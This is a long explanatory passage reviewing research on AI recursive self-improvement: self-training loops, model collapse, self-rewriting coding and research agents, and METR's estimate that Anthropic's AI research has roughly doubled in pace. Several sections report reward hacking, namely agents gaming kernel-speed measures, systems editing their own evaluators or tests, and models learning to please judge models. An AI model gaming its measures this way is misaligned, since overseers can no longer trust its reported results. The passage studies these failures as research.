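A second version of the objection uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes a Twitter user who argues that a program that predicts the world better must be more complex, that no program can write one more complex than itself, and that no program can therefore write a better predictor. The second premise is nearly right, since a program's output can be more complex than the program only by a fixed amount. But the first premise is false. As one commenter pointed out, a program could store a hundred points on the path of a ball thrown on the Moon and draw straight lines between them, but a formula for a parabola takes less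 space and predicts the path better. *Complexity and Intelligence*, an earlier post on the same argument, notes that a few million random changes to living things would greatly increase their complexity, but nobody would call that an improvement.

Both versions also ignore the time and effort needed to work something out. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a row of positions, one of which is marked. Suppose, similarly, that one of 1,024 boxes contains a coin. The contents of the boxes fully determine the coin's location, which is 10 bits of information, but someone with time to open only half of them learns 5.5 bits on average. Opening more boxes would increase what the searcher knows without adding to the information the boxes already contain.

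In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that the rules and learning algorithm behind AlphaZero take little space to write down, so by the standard measures its huge, superhuman network contains almost no information. They propose another measure, epiplexity, for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, a learner with unlimited power could compute every cell, but a limited one does better to learn that certain shapes keep their form and move. On this measure, computation can create information, though they warn that the structure a model learns may not help with any particular task.

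The objection does hold for facts that don't follow from anything available to the model. Deduction and search can produce a proof from axioms or a faster program from a slower one, but they can't determine the result of a measurement when existing evidence leaves that result open. For that, the model needs an experiment, a document or a sensor. *Dr. Zero* (2026), for example, uses the same question-setting arrangement to train agents that look things up, but relies on a search environment for the facts.

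### How the loop goes wrong, and how people notice

Model collapse is a loss of variety or accuracy over generations of models trained on one another's output. Zenil and colleagues give a simple mathematical model of it. In their model, diversity is the chance that two random outputs differ. If each generation learns only from N samples of the last, diversity is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each generation. With 100 samples per generation, about 37 per cent of the diversity is left after 100 generations. Rare outputs are the most likely to disappear, because a sample can easily miss them, leaving the next generation no examples to learn from.

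This describes bare resampling, which real training can avoid. Keeping the original data alongside the new, or mixing in outside data, can prevent the damage. If the outside share is a half in the first generation, then a third, a quarter and so on, the model's original error shrinks toward zero even though the outside share does too. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half the original error remains permanently. So the total correction across generations matters more than the share of synthetic text in any one generation, at least in this simplified case.

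Labels can also become less accurate over successive rounds. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a stronger model, mark samples of R-Zero's self-made labels. By its marking, 79 per cent were correct in the first round, 69 in the second and 63 in the third. The Solver's majority vote was wrong more often as the questions got harder, and the loop had no way to detect this. But wrong labels don't fully explain the later collapse. In a separate check, the smallest model began to decline while 71 per cent of its labels were right, whereas the 4-billion-weight model was still improving with 49 per cent. Huang and colleagues suspect that lost diversity or growing bias also contributed. When a single model both set and solved the questions, its labels were worse from the start and its performance peaked after one round.

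Using a model as the judge brings another risk, because training may teach the model to write answers that get high scores without being better. A survey by Chen and colleagues found this problem in loops where models reward themselves. It also discusses an earlier finding that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Nearly all the new systems in the survey use an outside signal, such as a search result or a program's output. To detect drift or inflated scores, developers need to keep a set of problems with trustworthy answers entirely out of the loop.

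### New abilities or better use of old ones

Even a real gain may come only from better use of abilities that a model already had. This seems to have happened in the self-rewriting experiment. In one session with a shorter length limit, the model ran out of space on four in five answers, but 96 per cent of those it finished were correct. Better use of existing abilities may also partly explain Absolute Zero's largest gains. Training on programming puzzles alone raised the 7-billion-weight coding model's average in mathematics from 23.9 to 39.1. Python puzzles can hardly have taught it that much mathematics, so it had probably learned a good deal in pre-training and was using it badly. The instruction-trained version of its sister model already scored 37.0.

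AlphaZero, however, shows that self-play can create ability, since it learned without any human games. The evidence for language models is weaker. The larger Absolute Zero models were still improving on tasks like those they had practised after 200 training steps, which is longer than one would expect if training were only making a quick change to their habits. R-Zero's Solver also improved from 44.0 to 50.5 per cent on the hardest questions the system generated.

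A better test would give the original model hundreds of attempts at each problem. If it eventually solves every problem the trained model solves, training has mostly made its good answers more frequent. If not, training has added something. Absolute Zero's benchmark scores come from one answer per problem, and R-Zero's from single answers or averages, so they can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

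The distinction may matter less for recursive self-improvement than it appears. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its success rate at each step to 90 per cent, it will complete the task about 35 per cent of the time. The model has learned no new step, but it can now do work it almost never completed before, possibly including some of the work of building its successor.

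### Where self-made data works

Chen and colleagues rank verifiers from proof checkers, the strongest, down to a model's unaided evaluation of its own output, and find that reported self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked verifiers. In games, formal mathematics and code with thorough tests, a model can already produce useful training data for itself, limited by computing power and the supply of problems at the right difficulty. Self-produced data is less reliable for ordinary mathematics questions without an answer key. In R-Zero's best case, using the majority vote as the answer worked for three rounds, but further rounds made the model worse.

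A model can restate and organise the facts it is given, as SEAL does, but the facts have to come from somewhere else. Models can help to find them. The web crawler Craw4LLM, for example, uses a model to decide which pages to fetch. It fetched 21 per cent of the pages, and models trained on them still reached over 95 per cent of the performance achieved with an ideal selection. This reduces the crawling needed, but the facts still come from pages that people wrote.

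Self-training is weakest where quality is a matter of judgement. Huang and colleagues say that R-Zero would be hard to apply to creative writing or dialogue, which lack clear criteria for a correct answer. Chen and colleagues discuss a study in which nine language models revised draft literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions improved fluency and style more than faithfulness to the original, so a reader who knew only the target language might have overestimated the progress.

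In AI research, a program can measure whether a change to the training code lowers a model's loss, and an AI system could learn from that result as it learns from a passed test. But according to Chen and colleagues, better verifiers alone would not solve the problem of choosing which questions deserve an experiment.

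## Testing whether a system can improve its own code and training methods

A model can improve code more easily than weights, and researchers have built systems that edit their own scaffolds or the programs that train new models. It is harder to find out whether a system that has improved its own code has also become better at improving it.

### From proof to test

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. According to *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, the program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its surroundings, and its goal, expressed as a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes). A proof searcher then goes through candidate rewrites, each paired with a candidate proof that the rewrite raises utility. When a proof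 is valid, the program makes the change, which may replace the proof searcher itself.

The proof must also show that making this change now is better than continuing to search for another, which is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. The guarantee holds only if the axioms are correct, and the machine cannot rewrite itself unless it finds a proof.

No one can prove in advance that a change to an agent built on a language model will improve it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running software tests, which may suit one setup but confuse the agent in another, depending on the model's training as well as the code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with a trial, by running each changed agent on a benchmark and checking its score. This makes self-rewriting practical, but it doesn't guarantee that a change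 is an improvement, because a benchmark covers a limited number of tasks and a bad change can pass it by luck.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent. The model inside it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays fixed, and the scaffold gives it one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
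2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, then another 140 if it ranks among the best so far.
5. If it works and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real Python projects, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes were sensible engineering, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, and making several attempts at a task and having a model choose among them. The archive also mattered, because two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower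 than their own parents.

The gains carried over to another model. When Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 19 per cent of the tasks with the first scaffold and 59.5 per cent with the best one. But the system couldn't change the model's weights, the archive or the rule for picking parents. Its designers also openly assumed that an agent that gets better at coding tasks gets better at modifying itself.

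Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, chose a task closer to AI development. Their system, AIDE², built by the company Weco AI, has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a problem such as training a model to reach a target score. It edits code and checks its public score until it has spent a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The outer loop keeps the new version only if its solutions do better on private data, which the research agent never sees.

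The outer loop ran on its own for eight days, proposing 99 rewrites and keeping seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the production agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks not used in the run, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the tasks that had guided the rewriting.

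The original agent always built on its best attempt so far. The final one spreads its attempts over five strategies, and every fifth step it carries the best solution over to a different strategy. It also no longer puts the whole history of its work into each prompt, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks and left money for more attempts. Some of the new code has no effect, however. One rule penalises scores that look like flukes, but when the researchers replayed it over past runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose.

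Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each round edits the best version found so far. But Weco's human-built agent did the editing throughout those eight days. The research agent became better at AI research without working on itself, so the run didn't test whether the agent had also become better at making such edits.

*Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba in which the same model attempts tasks and edits the text that guides it. It can change only that text, which consists of its instructions, a library of skills and its memory. The model first reads a collection of documents and sets itself practice tasks. Then it attempts training tasks, works out why it failed, edits the text and keeps an edit only if it fixes failures without causing new ones. On unseen legal questions that depend on a law firm's own knowledge, the share the system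 passed in full rose from 30 to 55 per cent with one model and from 35 to 46 per cent with another.

Recursa also saves notes on how its earlier learning went, and these could make it a better learner. But the legal scores only measure how well it answers questions, so a higher score could come from either better learning or more learning. People supplied the documents, the training tasks and a source of feedback.

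### Changing how models are trained

A better scaffold improves what an existing model can do, whereas a better training method can improve every model that follows. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that improves algorithms, has already changed the training of its own underlying model. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a fast Gemini model proposes many changes to a program, and a stronger one adds fewer but deeper suggestions. Automatic evaluators run and score the changed programs, and a database stores the promising ones for use in later prompts.

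AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This made the operation 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The work took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. Another AlphaEvolve program, which schedules jobs in Google's data centres, recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing power. In 2026, Google DeepMind reported further uses, and its chief scientist Jeff Dean said that AI running on TPUs, Google's AI chips, was helping to design the next generation of those chips.

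So the self-improvement loop exists, but this improvement was small. If Google had used the saving for more training, it would have had about 1 per cent more computing power. Under the 2022 scaling law, that lowers the loss of a model like Chinchilla by about 0.0004. The same improvement also can't be repeated many times. The figures suggest that the operation took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved only about 5 per cent.

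Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4AI-Bench* that gains from faster code always run out, because a program can't run faster than its chip allows. They think self-improvement can compound only if AI systems design better learning algorithms, meaning better rules for what a model learns from and how its weights change. To test this, they built a benchmark of ten real research projects. An agent has four hours and one high-end chip to improve a project's training code. The researchers then run the code from scratch for up to twelve hours and score the result with an evaluator that the agent can't access.

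A score of 0.1 means the agent's code did as well as the project's original code, and 1 means a perfect result. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot averaged 0.166 across 290 attempts. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 of the attempts, the agent made the project worse or produced no usable model.

These averages make the agents look further from good research than they are, because nobody could score 1 on some of the tasks. On one, a perfect score would require a model that predicts every word of a text with certainty. The results for individual tasks are more informative. On a task about removing weights from a model, where the original method did badly, most agents greatly improved the result. On supervised fine-tuning, a standard way to train a language model on worked examples, only one of the 29 configurations clearly beat the original code, and it raised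 the score only from 0.127 to 0.138.

Chi and colleagues could also classify 263 submissions by what the agents had changed. In 141 of them, the agents left the learning process alone and adjusted things like training time, the learning rate or which saved version to keep. In the other 122, they changed what the model was learning from, what it was optimising or how it updated its weights. Those 122 had an average score of 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger models made such changes more often, so the changes themselves may not have caused the higher scores.

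The share of submissions that changed the learning process rose from 8 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting to 64 per cent at the highest. This suggests that the agents could often make such changes but tried only when they thought for longer. A few agents went well beyond tuning. On a task that used reinforcement learning to teach a model a puzzle, some agents generated puzzles, computed the best move at every step and trained the model to imitate those moves. The trained model solved every test puzzle. This is a good method, but it works only where a program can find the best move.

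### Does the improved system improve better?

In an ordinary run, the improver and the system it works on change together, so a higher score for the final system doesn't show that it has become a better improver. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two systems that both score zero. Any improver can add 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. If an early improver works on the first and a later one on the second, the later one seems eight times as good, although the two are equally able.

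The swap test removes this confusion by giving the original improver and its updated version identical copies of one system to improve and the same budget. In an experiment on a system called MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated version added 7.2, which is direct evidence that the improver got better over one step.

Srikanth and colleagues ran a version of the test, which they call an ignition test, on AIDE². They took the research agent from step 47 of the eight-day run and had two improvers rewrite it for 50 steps, three times each. The improvers were the step-47 agent itself and Weco's human-built agent, and their average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The self-improved agent neared its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built one, but three runs each were too few to establish a difference.

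The self-improved agent was held to a demanding standard, the product of two years of human engineering, and performed about as well. It might well have beaten the simple agent that the eight-day run began with, but the test didn't include that agent. However, improvement can speed up only if each improver is better than the one that produced it, and the ignition test provides no evidence of that.

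Zhang and colleagues ran a different comparison on the Darwin Gödel Machine. In one version, the first agent made all the modifications, even after the system had produced improved descendants. That version's gains soon tapered off, while the full system continued to improve. So it helped to let improved agents make the modifications. But the two versions were soon modifying different agents, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from being better at making modifications and how much from having better agents to modify.

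Few papers go even that far. The audit by Chen and colleagues covers preprints up to October 2026 that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and 90 of them apply it to their own system. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, only four ran the full swap test. The later improver won in three of those, and the fourth had a mixed result. Another three papers used identical starting points but didn't state that the budgets were equal. Seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one, as Zhang and colleagues had done, nine made some other comparison, and three made none.

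Most papers measure the final product instead. Of the 90 papers, 81 tested the final system on something beyond the tasks used in development, but only 54 clearly kept the test tasks out of every development choice. Only 20 repeated the whole process and checked the results independently. These figures may be too high, because an AI assistant did much of the first classification. In a sample that people checked, the share with properly separate test tasks was 45 per cent, not 60.

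### How a rising score can mislead

A program can appear to improve even when all its changes are useless, because if it tests many changes and keeps any that score above the current best, it will accept some by luck. Chen and colleagues calculate that with 99 useless changes and independent random errors in the scores, the program will accept 4.2 on average. AIDE² accepted seven changes in its main run, and two and four in two repeat runs. Those counts alone are weak evidence of improvement, so the case for AIDE² depends on its results on the four outside benchmarks.

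Luck can't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's result as easily. Suppose none of its 80 rewrites had helped, and each new agent had a 20 per cent chance of solving each of 60 tasks. The luckiest agent would then score about 12 or 13 percentage points above 20 per cent, well short of the 30-point gain that Zhang and colleagues found.

The test used to measure self-improvement can also end up guiding it. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of improving the same coding agent. Two were the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Both used scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their search. A third method made seven variants per round and kept the top scorer on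 30 tasks. The fourth, the team's own system ELITE, used no task scores. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| Keep the top scorer | 91.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

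The two Gödel machines gained more than 26 points on the tasks that guided them and almost nothing on other tasks. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, by contrast, an agent developed on SWE-bench doubled its Polyglot score from 14 per cent. The difference may be due to that low starting score, since almost any sensible tool would help such a weak agent on all tasks. A better starting agent may have less room for general improvement and more to gain from fitting the test. The evidence is mixed, though, because both machines did improve on SWE-bench Verified with a second model.

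Reward hacking is a more direct way to get a misleading score. The system raises its measured result without doing what the measure was supposed to capture. In the audit, Chen and colleagues mention a robotics study in which new skills repeatedly passed their tests while the robot never completed the task. They also found 14 papers in which the system changed its own evaluator or tests, and 8 of these described no fixed outside standard for checking those changes.

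Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking by having their agents speed up kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on a chip. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into real training programs to check whether the speedup remained. The original agent had hacked the measure in 55 per cent of 38 cases, and the final AIDE² agent in 32 per cent. The drop is encouraging because nobody had selected for it, though no one knows which rewrite caused it. The human-built agent's rate was 39 per cent, only about three cases more than the final AIDE² agent's.

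The AIDE² agent also repaired a scoring program that crashed whenever a single test case failed. The researchers note that the agent fixed the fault rather than exploiting it. But the repair shows that the agent's code could affect how its own work was scored, and the agent could have introduced a less helpful patch in the same way.

Finally, a system can raise its score by using more computing power. An agent that makes five attempts at each task and submits the best one will usually beat an agent that makes one, even if it is no better in any other way. The Darwin Gödel Machine discovered a method like this, so part of its gain may come from extra computing power. AIDE² controls for this by giving every version the same amount of money per task. Only 33 of the 90 papers in the audit compared their system with an alternative on an equal budget.

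### What it costs to check

Checking whether a change helps takes far more work than proposing it. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, mostly because many agents had to attempt many tasks. A swap test takes even more work, since each data point is a complete improvement run. Srikanth and colleagues say they lacked the resources for enough runs to get a conclusive result from their ignition test.

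Smaller gains also take more testing to confirm. If one agent solves 50 per cent of tasks and another solves 52 per cent, researchers need about 5,000 independent attempts by each agent to tell them apart with the usual degree of confidence. For a difference of one point, they need about 20,000 each. During its search, the Darwin Gödel Machine never tested an agent on more than 200 tasks. A system that has already found the large improvements will therefore spend more and more of its time confirming small ones, or accept changes that don't help.

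ELITE avoids most of this cost. In each round, a model proposes seven improvements and writes each into a separate copy of the agent. It then reads all seven and combines the compatible ideas into one new agent. The only checks are automatic, such as whether the program starts and can call its tools. A full run took 4.9 hours and cost about 8 dollars, compared with 43 hours and 45 dollars for the Darwin Gödel Machine under the same conditions. With Claude Opus 5.5 and a different starting agent, ELITE raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 71.7 to 83.3 per cent and also improved the scores on the other two benchmarks.

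ELITE's success suggests that the model already had much of the knowledge needed to design a good coding agent and could apply it by reading the code. That may also limit how much the method can improve an agent. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, the first accepted change raised the score from 60 to 81.7 per cent, and four more raised it only to 86.7. The score also fell twice during the run. ELITE could not detect the drops, and the researchers found them only when they ran the benchmark afterwards.

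## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

An AI laboratory can build its next model sooner by giving ordinary research work to AI agents under human supervision, even if no agent rewrites itself. OpenAI uses its automated research intern in this way. It is hard to measure how much sooner the next model arrives. AI companies publish many figures on how much work their models do, but few on how fast the models improve.

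### What AI does inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase before the release of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By May 2026 the share was over 80 per cent. The count excludes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more with those included.

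Some of this work keeps the research going. In one case, a routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates this would normally have taken two or three days. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged success, though, and may share some of the agent's blind spots.

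Anthropic also gives every new model the same small research task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These results are useful for comparing models, but they don't show that real training could be sped up 52-fold, because the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved. AlphaEvolve, working on code that Google's engineers had already tuned, cut Gemini's training time by only 1 per cent.

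In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a more open problem from AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered about 23 per cent of the gap, while the agents recovered 97 per cent. If the weak supervisor scored 60 per cent and the strong model 80, the researchers' result would be 64.6 per cent and the agents' 79.4.

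The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They worked 800 hours between them, compared with perhaps 80 for two people in a working week, and used about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Having a clear score probably helped the agents a great deal, since they could try many ideas and quickly see which worked. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

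Researchers often have to decide what to try next without a score to guide them. To test how well models do this, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. It gave various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A Claude model that was shown how the session ended then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent.

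The researcher had chosen badly in all 129 of those moments. In another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's only about 20 per cent of the time. Even if researchers chose badly half the time, the model's suggestion would be better about 42 per cent of the time on these figures. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is good evidence that the models are getting better at suggesting next moves, but it doesn't show that they choose better than researchers do.

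### Why output per person overstates the gain

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Code can also pass automatic tests without being good enough to merge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, looked at recent AI-written solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and reported in its *Notes* that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them.

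Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic models, eight times the code still implies a labour uplift of more than two, if each line is as good and as concise as before. In one such model, research output equals code to the power s times all other work to the power 1 − s. If s is a third and other work stays the same, eight times the code doubles output, because the cube root of eight is two. If half the new code is padding, useful code rises only fourfold and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

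AI also changes what work people choose to do, because it reduces the effort required. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so they didn't save the company four years of labour, and it had valued them at less than that.

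A survey that METR (2026) published in May measured these two effects separately. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR gives reasons to doubt that even these gains are as large as respondents reported.

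Anthropic's staff gave higher estimates. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains that a literal fourfold uplift would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if each technical employee could instead fit four hours of work into every hour, including thinking, writing and meetings. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the Mythos announcement, estimated that AI sped up engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

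Small staff surveys can also have ordinary flaws in design and scoring. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

### What happened when METR timed developers

A trial METR ran in early 2025 gives a stronger reason to distrust self-reports. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they wanted to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers believed AI made them faster, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

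The trial ran from February to June 2025, so its AI tools are now very old, and its result is weak evidence of how useful AI is today. It is still important evidence that skilled people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, as well as by how much. Anthropic cites METR's research as one reason to expect the estimates in its own staff poll to be too high.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 and reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks the following February (METR 2026). For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4 per cent less time (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference to task time.

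METR doesn't trust these figures and thinks they are probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some stayed out of the study. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish "in just 2 hours" but that would otherwise take "20 hours". Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

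A trial of this kind can understate how much time AI saves, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI are the most likely to be missing. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and two take one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26 per cent. If the developer withholds the two tasks where AI helps most, the study measures a fall from 80 hours to 72, a saving of 10 per cent.

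Timing tasks is also getting harder, because developers who set an agent to work on one task often turn to another while they wait, and then can't say how long the first one took. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and trials that assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Even a perfect trial would measure only how fast people finish tasks. Finding out whether AI development is accelerating also requires measuring how fast the models improve.

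### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, measures this more directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR staff had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the analysis but did not pay METR.

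The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. An index also has to put easy and hard tests on one scale. If one model improves from 90 to 95 per cent on an old benchmark and another from 10 to 30 per cent on a new one, the index's builders have to decide how much progress each gain represents. When METR varied its assumptions, including how difficulty is spread across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1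 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make some of the apparent acceleration an error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the lower figure may reflect the other developers' models more than Anthropic's pace.

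Adding unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR never tried these models, but it had their benchmark scores and the dates when most Anthropic employees got access to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. The newer internal models make that harder to believe. However, Anthropic may have been progressing unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make its later pace look more impressive.

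Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the important qualification that the estimate was for well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and nobody knows how well it applies to messier work.

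The team was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the effect, perhaps 80 per cent. The team estimated this share by judgement rather than measuring it, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

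Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers accelerate. That motive is reasonable, particularly to anyone who worries about acceleration, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

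Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). The report also expressed less confidence than before, because Anthropic's most concrete tests were becoming too easy to detect further improvement. Brinsa adds that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. But METR and Anthropic used much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

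The result surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who has modelled this kind of acceleration, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### From a doubled pace to a labour uplift of ten

If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have more than doubled the speed of the researchers, because progress also depends on chips. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the researchers' speedup. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

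The calculation treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the quality of the training methods. A better method acts as a compute multiplier, so one that produces the same model with half the computing power has a multiplier of two. Suppose chips and better methods each used to contribute a factor of ten per year, for a combined hundredfold increase. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, which is a ten-thousandfold increase. If chips still contribute only a factor of ten, methods must contribute a factor of a thousand. That is three tenfold steps in a year instead of one, so methods must improve three times as fast.

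If methods had already accounted for two thirds of the earlier progress, the same reasoning would give a factor of 2.5. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Better methods need experiments as well as researchers, and experiments also use chips. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, which gives the formula

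speed of improvement in methods = √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, doubling the rate at which methods improve takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. This gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

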